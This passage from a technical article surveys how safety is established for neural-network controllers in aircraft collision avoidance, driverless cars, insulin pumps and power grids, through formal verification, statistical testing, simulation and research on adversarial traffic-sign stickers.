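The analysis applies this step to a whole set of states at once. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) notes that the exact result generally cannot be computed for nonlinear motion and neural controllers. Tools therefore compute a larger set guaranteed to contain every true successor state, and repeat this second by second. If none of the sets includes a collision, the system is safe. If one does, the collision may be real or may exist only among the extra states the approximation added.

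The extra states accumulate with each step. Tools often describe a set of positions by a box. When the ownship turns, the intruder's position rotates relative to it, and the tool has to draw a larger upright box around the tilted one. In a strong turn of 3 degrees per second, a square box becomes about 5 per cent wider every second, so after a minute it is about twenty times as wide, although the true set of positions has not grown. Cutting the starting set into many small boxes reduces the problem but takes more computing time.

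Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, used this method to prove two simplified systems safe. They divided the possible encounters into cells, used a neural network verifier to find every advisory that each cell could produce, and worked out which cells the aircraft could enter next. The vertical system tells a pilot to climb or descend. Its proof assumes that the intruder flies level and allows the pilot's acceleration to differ from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared. With that allowance, the smallest possible vertical separation was 101 feet, just above the 100-foot minimum. The proof failed when the allowance was raised to 6 feet per second squared.

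A three-second delay in the pilot's response also made collisions reachable. The pilot might still be climbing on an old advisory when the network switched to "descend". The aircraft would then pass through the intruder's altitude, and the network would reverse its advice again. Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule against second reversals, and the proof then succeeded.

The horizontal system, which resembles ACAS Xu, was harder to prove safe. The proof assumed fixed aircraft speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second and took 227 hours of processor time. It guaranteed a separation of 1,046 feet, but failed when the turn rates varied even slightly. Networks retrained to give more alerts tolerated variations of 0.2 degrees per second. Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove safety when the two aircraft flew at the same speed, or when the position measurements were off by up to 5 per cent.

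Clavière and colleagues applied forward analysis to the ACAS Xu networks themselves, again at fixed speeds and with both aircraft at the same altitude. They covered every instant of the flight, whereas Julian and Kochenderfer had checked only once a second. After about 12 days of computing, they had proved 90.3 per cent of the starting states safe. The remaining 9.7 per cent may include real collisions, or the apparent collisions may all come from the approximation. Intruders approaching from the left or right were the hardest cases, where they proved only about 75 per cent of the starting states safe.

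### Working backwards from the collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, reversed the search and covered the full operating range of speeds for both aircraft. They assumed favorable conditions: each aircraft keeps a constant speed during the encounter, the intruder flies straight, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows each advisory exactly and immediately. A real system would have to cope with much worse, but it should at least be safe under these conditions.

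They also rounded each state to a grid before passing it to the network, a step called quantisation. The rounded system has a finite number of possible inputs, like a large lookup table, so Bak and Tran could find its output anywhere by simply running the network. The search then works as follows:

1. Divide all collision states into small partitions.
2. For each partition, compute where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the last advisory. The equations of motion have an exact inverse, so this adds no extra states.
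3. Run the networks on the grid points in that earlier set, and keep only those where the system would really have given that advisory.
4. Repeat until no states are left, which clears the partition, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart. That is where encounters begin, so the search has found a path from an ordinary start to a collision.
5. Replay that start on the original networks, without rounding. If they avoid the collision, make the grid finer and search again.

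The first attempt used steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. This produced 1,267,200 partitions, the product of 4 squares covering the collision circle, 11 bands of ownship speed, 12 bands of intruder speed, 240 headings, 5 previous advisories and 2 cases for vertical motion (the aircraft are at the same altitude or converging on it).

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the aircraft also collided when Bak and Tran ran the original networks from the same starting point. In one case, a slow ownship received the order to turn as soon as the intruder came into range but could not get out of the way in time. A longer range might prevent that collision.

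In a more worrying case, a tail chase, the intruder approached from behind while the ownship was already moving out of the intruder's path. The system then issued an advisory to turn, which took the ownship back into that path, so the advisory created the danger. Developers usually judge such systems by comparing the number of collisions with and without them over many simulated encounters. A system can do well on that measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

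Another collision, at the end of a 159-second encounter, likely happened because of how the network receives angles. A few seconds before the collision, the direction to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees, and the advisory jumped from weak left to strong right. The two angles are the same direction but opposite extremes of the network's input.

Bak and Tran then looked for conditions under which the system was safe. Using a finer grid, they proved the quantised system safe for ownship speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took about 32 minutes and checked 3.7 million cases. At 964.1 feet per second, they found a collision in the original system. The safe range has little practical use, because it is around the speed of sound and few drones fly that fast.

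The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft that meet head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision circle in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the sets would extend the method to continuous time. The collisions they found are real violations of the specification even with one-second checks.

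These results all concern an early prototype of the compressed networks. Bak and Tran did not test the lookup tables or any system in service, so the results do not show that the fielded ACAS Xu has the same faults.

### What random simulation missed

Earlier researchers had evaluated the networks with 1.5 million simulated encounters, drawn from realistic flight patterns and including sensor noise. Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of the same size for each of the two vertical cases under their own idealised assumptions, with starting states spread evenly over the operating range.

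| | Same altitude | Converging altitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of collisions per 1.5 million simulations | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest ownship in any simulated collision (feet per second) | 452.3 | 343.0 |
| Fastest ownship in a collision found by backward search (feet per second) | 881.6 | 964.1 |

When the two aircraft's altitudes are converging, a tester who ran a single batch would have about a 93 per cent chance of seeing no collision. Even 150 million simulations missed the collisions at higher ownship speeds. The simulations also produced no collision with an intruder slower than 927.6 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 390.1 feet per second.

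These counts are not accident rates, because real traffic is not spread evenly over all speeds and angles. Collisions this rare in a random sample may also be rare in service, but an average of 0.07 is not enough to distinguish a safe system from one that fails under particular conditions.

The backward search also took little computation. At the fixed speeds that Julian and Kochenderfer used for their horizontal system, it finished in 60.6 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors. That is at most about two CPU-hours, compared with 227 for theirs, even though the networks were larger. However, the guarantee covers only the quantised system, so a manufacturer who wanted to rely on it would have to build the rounding into the product.

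### Guarantees without a time limit

Many closed-loop verification tools cover only a fixed period, often a few seconds, but a car's cruise control has to be safe however long the trip lasts. Julian and Kochenderfer got around this limit by computing the set of reachable states until it stopped changing. The set does not always stop changing, especially when the approximation keeps adding states.

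Differential dynamic logic offers another way. It is a formal language for reasoning about programs that control physical systems, and it can describe both a controller's separate decisions and the continuous motion between them. In this logic, [α]ψ means that ψ holds after every possible run of the program α. For a car following another at a distance, the safety claim is

start conditions → [(controller; motion)\*] gap > 0

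The star means "repeated any number of times", so the claim has no time limit.

The proof depends on an invariant, a condition that is true at the start, rules out a crash, and stays true after every permitted action. Suppose the car ahead holds a constant speed, and the car behind is closing on it at *v* metres per second and can brake at 7 metres per second squared. The car behind needs *v*²/14 metres to match speeds, so a suitable invariant is that the gap is larger than *v*²/14 metres. At a closing speed of 14 metres per second, that is 14 metres. If the controller chooses an action ten times a second, accelerating at 2 metres per second squared until the next choice will shrink the gap by about 1.4 metres and raise the required gap to about 14.4 metres. The controller may therefore accelerate at this rate only if the gap is now more than about 15.8 metres.

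The network then has to pass a single-step check. For every gap and speed that satisfies the invariant, it must choose an acceleration that keeps the invariant true. Unlike the rule about turning when an intruder is ahead, this check implies safety for the whole trip. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) derives such checks automatically from a proof that a general control strategy is safe. These checks often contain squares and products, which most verifiers cannot handle, so the paper's tool encloses each curve between straight lines and then tests any apparent counterexample exactly.

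For cruise control, the tool either proved a network safe or listed all its counterexamples in 47 to 300 seconds. Teuber and colleagues also analysed vertical collision-avoidance networks with an intruder in level flight. They proved the advisories safe when the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend", but found thousands of unsafe regions for each of the other six previous advisories. In one example, a pilot was following an advisory to climb when the network issued one to descend, and a near mid-air collision followed six seconds later. When the intruder was climbing or descending, they found counterexamples even in the two cases they had proved safe for level flight.

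This is consistent with Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for their vertical system, because Teuber and colleagues studied larger networks and started from every state that satisfied the invariant, including states that an aircraft under the network's control might never enter. Their largest networks had 270 ReLUs, about as many as a single ACAS Xu network. They also trained a network to steer a zeppelin in changing wind. The network did very well on average, but the analysis showed that unlikely gusts made it unsafe in large parts of its input range.

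Work in 2025 and 2026 has tried to reduce the computation that closed-loop proofs need and to make their assumptions more realistic. *Closing the Loop* (2026) aims to extend branch and bound, which the best single-network verifiers use, to analyse a network and nonlinear motion together. Earlier tools either translated the network into the terms of control theory, which limited how well they could analyse it, or analysed the network and the motion separately and then combined the results. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) drops the assumption that the controller knows its state exactly, and *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) covers controllers that act on images.

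Developers can also change a system's design to make it easier to verify. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) studies hybrids that combine a neural network, which saves memory, with a lookup table, which is easier to prove correct. Formal evidence for one such ACAS Xu controller already refers to the objectives of AS6983, a forthcoming aviation standard for machine learning.

### Guaranteed safe AI

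Every closed-loop proof needs a model of how the world behaves, a specification of what must not happen, and a way to check the system against both. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using this pattern for advanced AI in general. Its 17 authors include Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who also co-wrote the 2016 research agenda, and Clark Barrett, who worked on Reluplex. Under the proposal, a verifier would use the world model to work out the consequences of a powerful AI system's outputs, and check them against the specification before the system could act on the world. The result could be a yes or no, or a bound on a probability, such as "at most a 1 per cent chance of overheating".

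The main objection is that nobody has a complete model of a street, a human body or a power grid. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while engineers need to know what happens in the world. Software engineers for the Perseverance Mars rover verified that its landing program would not fail because of internal bugs, but this did not guarantee that the rover would land. Despite heavy investment, driverless cars do not come with a proof that they will not crash. Dickson expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods.

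He notes that in 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the same point in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that some proposals would need "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be incomplete and still support a valid proof. It only has to be sound, meaning that what happens always lies within the range the model allows. For example, a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is accurate, though not exact. She adds that a monitor could compare the model with incoming data and switch to a simpler backup controller if the two disagreed.

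This answers the demand for a complete simulation, but a sound model may still be too broad to be useful. Suppose an insulin pump has to bring a patient's blood glucose down from 12 millimoles per litre to between 4 and 10. If each unit of insulin lowers glucose by between 1 and 4, a dose of 2 units is certain to work. But if the model also has to cover exercise, illness and unusual patients, the range might be 0.5 to 6. The pump would then need to give 4 units to be sure of getting down to 10, and those 4 units could lower glucose by 24, which would kill the patient. The wider model is sound, but under it no dose is provably both safe and sufficient. Streets have a similar problem. A sound model has to allow for anyone on the pavement stepping out, and a car that had to be able to stop for all of them could hardly drive past people waiting at a bus stop.

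A commenter on Ammann's essay called the claim that useful models of this kind are feasible "risible", and added that a real guarantee would make runtime monitoring pointless. The second objection is wrong, because a monitor can check whether the proof's assumptions still hold. The first is harder to dismiss. Ammann's own example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, whose designers approximated the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The robot beats most human players, but Ammann acknowledges that the approximation has no certified limit on its error.

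### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) planned the largest test of these ideas. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 with David Dalrymple as director. The programme planned to develop a "gatekeeper" AI that would check other systems' outputs, and to demonstrate it in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (April 2025) reported that nine teams would work on methods for safety-critical uses.

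The programme has since moved away from physical systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that he had stopped an £18 million competition to develop specialised machine learning because he expected fast-improving general-purpose models to gain most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, although existing projects will run to their scheduled end. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Ammann has taken over as director, and Dalrymple remains as technical adviser.

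The objection about incomplete models is weaker in cybersecurity because software is already a formal object. Ammann's May 2026 programme thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, cites an earlier US project in which verified software components, including some on a crewed helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers.

She is more cautious about physical systems, and writes that directly proving a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be tractable. She suggests instead training a second network to produce a certificate, a mathematical function that is hard to find but much easier to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until the system settles, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. Teuber and colleagues reported in 2024 that related methods had not handled controllers with more than 30 units in settings similar to theirs.

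The programme ends in late 2027. Ammann still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later applications and has not decided whether to open another funding call for them before then.

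## Simulation and track testing

Developers who cannot prove a system safe can still run it many times and count its failures. They don't need to define a pedestrian mathematically to do this, and they can test the whole car, including its sensors. But dangerous failures are rare, so only a very long record without them is much evidence of safety.

### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs a clean run so long that a system with failure rate *p* would manage it only 5 per cent of the time:

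(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The 3 appears because ln 0.05 is −2.996, and ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in 1,000 trials therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied this calculation to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Showing that the fleet was better than human drivers would take far longer, because it means detecting a small difference between two small rates.

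| Miles needed | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To show a rate 20 per cent below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row is a best case because it assumes no deaths during the test. By the same method, a single death would raise the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million. The second row assumes 95 per cent confidence and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

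Waymo's 200 million driverless miles make the 2016 figures look more attainable, at least for injuries and crashes. But Waymo gathered those miles while carrying passengers, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what a developer could show before release.

Testing cannot feasibly verify aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. It would take three billion hours without such a failure, or 34 years with 10,000 aircraft flying nonstop. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) also ruled out fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. They considered a small program that processed one input a minute and had to be rid of 17 bugs to meet the aviation target. They calculated that finding the last of those bugs would take about 42 years, even if the tests ran a thousand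 times faster than real time.

### What an update does to the evidence

The 3/*p* rule assumes that *p* stays the same throughout the test. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, a specialist in software reliability, who defends RAND's conclusion but points out that it holds only if the system and its use don't change. Both change with driverless cars. If a fleet drives two million miles a week and receives new software every month, each version accumulates about nine million miles. A month without a death then shows only that the rate is below one death in three million miles, a limit about thirty times the human rate.

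With conventional code, an engineer can argue that a change to the wipers does not affect the brakes, but retraining a neural network may change every weight in it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore holds that testing must use the software version the safety claim covers, and that carrying over evidence from earlier versions of a learned component is probably infeasible. Fixing a fault creates the same difficulty, because the repaired program is a new one. Littlewood and Wright studied how long the next failure-free run should be after a failure interrupts testing.

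Discarding all the old evidence also seems wrong, so statisticians have looked for a middle course. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states a few modest beliefs about the failure rate, then takes the most pessimistic result from all the probability distributions that fit them. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies this method to a car that has driven through a winter and now faces summer. The assessor is 80 per cent sure, for each season, that the car fails in fewer than one scenario in 10,000, and 90 per cent sure that summer is no worse than winter. The assessor wants to support the weaker claim that the car fails in fewer than one scenario in 1,000. In this example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure support the claim as much as about 120 such summer scenarios.

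That makes extra winter driving a poor substitute for summer driving, even when the car's software has not changed. It also stops helping after a while, because doubt remains about whether summer is no worse than winter. The 2020 paper *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* extended the approach to new software versions, but somebody still has to justify the belief that the new version is no worse than the old one.

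### Scenario libraries and replayed crashes

Most miles of driving are uneventful, so developers try to skip them by testing software on scenarios. A scenario is a short traffic situation, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, with adjustable details like walking speed, distance and light. A library holds thousands of scenarios, and developers can run every new software version through them overnight.

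The number of combinations grows quickly. Eight details with ten settings each give 100 million versions of the parked van. A pass rate also does not directly measure safety. A car that passes 99 per cent of a scenario library may be very safe or very dangerous, depending on how often the other 1 per cent occurs on real roads. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites an argument that scenario testing needs firmer statistical rules for deciding when to stop and estimating how much risk is left.

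Scoring a planned path is also difficult. Early benchmarks scored a car's plan by how closely it matched the path a human driver had taken in the same place. Suppose a plan follows the lane but is 3 metres per second slower than the human for four seconds. It ends up 12 metres behind, with an average error of 6 metres. A plan that matches the human's speed but swerves two metres onto the pavement has an average error below 2 metres, so it gets the better score. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) describes this flaw and NAVSIM, a benchmark the research group built to avoid it. NAVSIM plays each plan forward for a few seconds and scores safety, comfort and progress, though the car cannot revise its plan during those seconds.

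Recorded crashes can supply scenarios for simulation. In 2021, John Scanlon, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with the company's software in place of one of the human drivers. When the software replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, it avoided every crash. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82 per cent of crashes and made a further 10 per cent less severe.

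The result is encouraging, but it covers only crashes that human drivers caused, often by speeding or running a red light. A learned driver can fail in ways that no archive of human crashes contains. The replays also require guesswork, because the other driver might have acted differently if the car had braked earlier than the human did. Salako and Muhammad point to the same difficulty in judging a safety monitor that applies the brakes. A safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary, so an analyst has to simulate what would have happened without it, and the judgment depends on how accurate that simulation is.

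### Searching for the likeliest failure

Testers can use an algorithm to search for scenarios instead of writing them by hand. One such method, adaptive stress testing, looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure. Probability matters because nearly any vehicle can be made to crash in a simulator, for instance by having an oncoming car swerve into its lane at the last moment, and engineers learn little from such a crash.

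*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a search algorithm that controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as wind, sensor noise or other pilots' actions, while the system under test responds as it normally would. Each step adds the logarithm of the chosen disturbance's probability to the algorithm's score. If the run ends without a failure, the algorithm loses points in proportion to how far apart the aircraft stayed. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely path to a collision gets the highest total score. The distance penalty guides the search toward collisions. Because the algorithm needs no access to the system's inner workings, it can test a finished product.

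Lee and colleagues tried this on a prototype of ACAS X. They took 100 starting positions from a statistical model of US air traffic, chosen as likely to lead to trouble, and let the algorithm steer the pilots' manoeuvres. It found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot takes to react to an alert. The pilot then obeyed an order to climb that had made sense when the system issued it, but the pilot's aircraft was now below the other one. Other cases needed an unusually tight turn together with a steep descent, or a pilot who first did the opposite of what the alert advised.

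The algorithm was designed to cause collisions, so the 18 per cent is not a collision rate. In 75 million separate simulated encounters that were not steered towards collisions, near mid-air collisions occurred in about 3.6 of every 10,000, compared with 4.4 for the older system. Random simulation had missed some of the ACAS Xu collisions. A guided search can also miss collisions, so some may exist in the 82 cases where it found none.

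One variant of the method tests updates by running the old and new systems side by side under the same disturbances and looking for events in which only the new one fails. Researchers have since applied stress testing to flight management computers, in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), and to cars. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reported that deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error, found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by a tree search, and used less computation.

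### Reweighting rare events

Stress testing finds failures but doesn't measure how often they happen. Testers can estimate that rate with importance sampling, in which they make dangerous events more common in the simulator than in reality, then weight the results to correct for the difference.

Suppose a car crashes only after another driver cuts in sharply, which happens on one trip in 100,000, and that it then crashes one time in ten. The true rate is one crash per million trips, and a tester would need about 50 million ordinary simulated trips to see 50 crashes. The tester instead makes the cut-in happen on half of all trips:

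- 1,000 simulated trips contain about 500 cut-ins and 50 crashes.
- Each crash counts for its natural probability divided by its probability in the test, or 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002.
- The 50 crashes add up to 0.001, and dividing by 1,000 trips gives 0.000001, or one in a million.

This gives the same answer with a fifty-thousandth of the work, but it depends on the estimate of one cut-in per 100,000 trips. If drivers cut in ten times as often, the car crashes ten times as often as the test predicts. The method also requires every event that can cause a crash to have some chance of appearing in the test. If black ice causes ten crashes per million trips and the simulator has no ice, the calculation still returns one per million, with a misleadingly narrow margin of error.

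In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Feng, Sun and colleagues extended this idea well beyond earlier methods, which handled short scenes with a few vehicles because the weights become unstable when many drivers each make many choices. The team trained a neural network to decide when a surrounding car should do something dangerous, while all the other cars kept driving as people do. Training such a network is hard because almost nothing in ordinary traffic is relevant to a crash. The team therefore discarded the uneventful moments, which made up 99.3 per cent of the data in one experiment, and trained the network on the rest.

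On a simulated two-lane road, the method needed about 91,000 tests to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent, compared with 190 million for ordinary simulation. The team then drove a real Lincoln sedan, running the open-source software Autoware, on a motorway track and an urban track in Michigan, where it reacted to virtual traffic as if the traffic were there. The estimates settled after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, whereas testing with ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million on each. The often-quoted claim that the method is up to 100,000 times faster comes from these track tests.

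The speed-up is measured in tests, so it excludes the work of training the network and collecting the traffic data. It also falls on longer drives, to about 940 times for a simulated 25-kilometre trip. More importantly, Feng and colleagues covered only the shape of the road and the moving vehicles, two of the six layers engineers use to describe a driving scene. They did not cover weather, roadworks or temporary signs. Because the traffic was virtual, the tests could also reveal little about whether the car's sensors would have noticed a real vehicle.

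### Simulators that generate the world

Older driving simulators either replay recorded drives or resemble video games, with roads and cars that artists have modelled. The newest ones are neural networks that generate what the car's sensors would record next, given what the car does. Developers also call these world models, although they are far less precise than the models that a safety proof needs.

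Waymo (2026) announced its version in February. It builds on Genie 3, a general video-generating model from Google DeepMind, and produces matching camera and lidar data. In one demonstration, the simulation begins with a real encounter with a wrong-way driver and switches seamlessly to generated images as Waymo's car takes evasive action. Other examples include an elephant and a tornado, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*. In November, Dobler (2026) reported in *BirdDreams* on a model from Nvidia and the Korean university KAIST in which surrounding traffic reacts to the car's manoeuvres.

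Simulating rare scenes helps most with finding faults. A test with an elephant on an American road can expose a weakness, but it can't contribute to a crash rate because nobody knows how often that happens. Importance sampling needs the natural frequencies of events, and a model that makes convincing video doesn't necessarily get those frequencies right.

Researchers outside the large companies now also have a shared closed-loop test. KE:SAI, Nvidia and the University of Hong Kong's OpenDriveLab are running a contest on AlpaSim, a photorealistic neural simulator, with test scenes that entrants cannot see beforehand. Hiding the scenes makes it harder to tune a model to the test. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) observes that existing fully open driving models either work on a single benchmark or need separately tuned weights for each one. If a model has to be retuned when it moves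 from one simulator to another, its score in either is weak evidence of how it would drive on a road. KE:SAI's own model uses the same recipe across six benchmarks, and beat two of Nvidia's models in AlpaSim after less than a day of training.

Much of the checking still compares one simulator with another. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Wei Cao, Marcel Hallgarten and colleagues found that a test requiring little computation explained about 80 per cent of the variation in closed-loop simulator scores, up from 70 per cent for the best earlier method. The test can save computing time, but this result does not show how well closed-loop scores predict performance on real streets.

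### Simulated patients

Medicine has gone furthest in replacing other evidence with simulation. An automated insulin system reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts a pump. Developers used to test the control algorithm on animals before trying it on people. In January 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padua as a substitute for the animal tests.

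*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (2009), by Boris Kovatchev, Marc Breton and colleagues, describes the simulator. It contains 300 virtual people with type 1 diabetes, divided equally between adults, adolescents and children, who differ in how fast they absorb a meal and how strongly they respond to insulin. Tests on a few dogs could not cover that range, and the simulator gives results in minutes. An algorithm that passed still had to go through human trials, so an error in the simulator could let a bad algorithm reach patients in a supervised clinic but could not by itself put it on sale.

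The simulator's first version kept a virtual patient's response to insulin the same all day, although real patients' responses vary, and it left out the body's own defence against low glucose. Its makers added that defence in 2013. Roberto Visentin and colleagues then compared the revised simulator with measurements from 24 people over 96 meals and found that it reproduced their glucose levels well. Such a comparison is possible because glucose can be tracked as a single number over time, whereas a street has no measure that simple.

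A learned controller raises a further problem, because it may be trained in the same simulator that is later used to test it. Ian Fox, Joyce Lee and colleagues did this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (2020), with 30 virtual patients. The total time with low glucose fell from 4,610 simulated days under a standard algorithm to 6 under the learned controller. Some of this reduction may come from the network learning regularities in the simulator's equations that no human body shares, and more tests in the same simulator could not reveal how much.

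### Simulated grids

Letting an untested algorithm practise on a national grid would be too dangerous, so the French transmission operator RTE has run contests called "Learning to Run a Power Network" on simulated grids. Every five simulated minutes, an agent can switch lines, rearrange connections inside a substation or change the output of generators. Rearranging connections costs almost nothing and can relieve an overloaded line, but there are so many possible arrangements that human operators use only a few. If a line stays overloaded, it disconnects and its load moves to other lines. The failure may then spread until part of the grid loses power, which ends the run.

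Antoine Marot, Benjamin Donnot and colleagues reviewed the 2020 contest, which drew more than 300 participants, in *Learning to Run a Power Network Challenge* (2021). One track had an opponent that kept disconnecting lines, and the other used a larger grid with a changing share of renewable power. An agent that did nothing scored 0, one that survived every scenario scored 80, and the last 20 points were for reducing energy losses. A team from the Chinese company Baidu won both tracks, scoring roughly 60 on the first and 25 on the second.

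The winning agents found long sequences of switching that kept a stressed grid running, and the organisers described one of the performances as superhuman. But a score of 25 is far below the 80 given for completing every scenario, and each scenario that ended early would have been a blackout on a real grid.

Agents in the contest also had an advantage over control-room operators. They could test an action in the contest's own simulator before committing to it, so their forecasts used the same physics that then decided the outcome. The simulator computes a series of steady states five minutes apart. It leaves out the swings in voltage and frequency that can bring down a grid within seconds, so an agent trained only in this simulator has had no chance to learn about them.

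### What the makers did not imagine

The main objection to simulation is that it can only test for what its makers put in. The black ice, the constant insulin response and the missing voltage swings are all examples of this. Running the simulation more times doesn't help, because every run has the same omission.

To measure the gap between simulation and reality, Daniel Fremont, Edward Kim and colleagues ran the same tests in simulation and on a Californian test track, using a real car and a dummy pedestrian (*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2020). Of the tests that looked unsafe in simulation, 62.5 per cent were unsafe on the track. Of those that looked safe, 93.3 per cent were safe. The number of track runs was small. A simulator this accurate is useful for choosing which tests to run during expensive track time, but it can't support a claim of one failure in a million,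 because about one in fifteen of the tests that looked safe in simulation was unsafe on the track.

Few simulator builders claim that much. Krecht (2026), in *Development of a High-Fidelity Simulation of Silesia Ring with ROS 2 Integration*, compared a model of a Polish racetrack with data from a real vehicle and concluded that it was good enough for developing algorithms, a more modest use than certifying them. Waymo makes a more ambitious claim in reply to the objection. TTNews reported that a Waymo spokeswoman accepted that traditional simulators are limited by the road data their makers collect, but said the new model lets the company explore situations its fleet never observed.

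Simulation is a reasonable way to test rare events, such as meeting an elephant. It works less well for the failures that have troubled Waymo, which recalled its cars in 2026 over flooded roads and motorway roadworks, both familiar to drivers. DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese column on why world models get stuck at roadworks, argues that real roads combine familiar elements with particular speeds, traffic and temporary signs in more ways than any simulator can cover. It doesn't blame the world model itself, and recommends that companies turn each real failure into new simulated tests as fast as possible. This is sensible, but it means companies discover these faults only after cars fail on the road.

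Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation and scenario tests, but doubted that any method could establish how safe driverless cars are before the public used them. They also proposed pilot programmes with rules that change as evidence comes in. Salako and Muhammad describe a statistical version of this approach, called confidence bootstrapping. A company starts with a fleet so small that even a pessimistic estimate predicts little harm over the next period of driving, and adds cars only as miles without harm improve the estimate.

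## Security experiments and real attacks

Crash rates from simulation do not account for attackers, who can cause a rare failure on demand. Security researchers therefore study how much skill, access and equipment an attack requires, and which defences make it harder.

An attacker can deceive a learned component's sensors, corrupt its training data or the model itself, or break into the ordinary computers and networks around it. Machine-learning researchers have concentrated on sensors and training data, but every cyberattack known to have caused a blackout went through ordinary computers.

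### Stickers on stop signs

In a 2018 experiment, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. A neural network mistook it for a different sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8 per cent of the frames they filmed from a moving car. However, the researchers had trained the network themselves and could inspect all its weights. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first success against a commercial system, using altered signs that consistently fooled it in real driving.

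Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested how well published attacks work on cars on sale. They borrowed or rented four recent models from popular brands and used stickers to try to hide stop signs and speed-limit signs from them. Carmakers keep their software secret, so the team designed the stickers on publicly available networks, using three published methods. Of the 30 combinations of car, sign and sticker, 28 never worked. The other two hid the stop sign from one of the cars in all three runs. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6 per cent for attacks transferred from one network to another.

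The team ran each combination only three times, at 5 miles per hour on a sunny rooftop car park. By the calculation behind the 3/*p* rule, three failures in three runs rule out only success rates above 63 per cent. The 84 consecutive failures across 28 combinations are stronger evidence, although the combinations differ.

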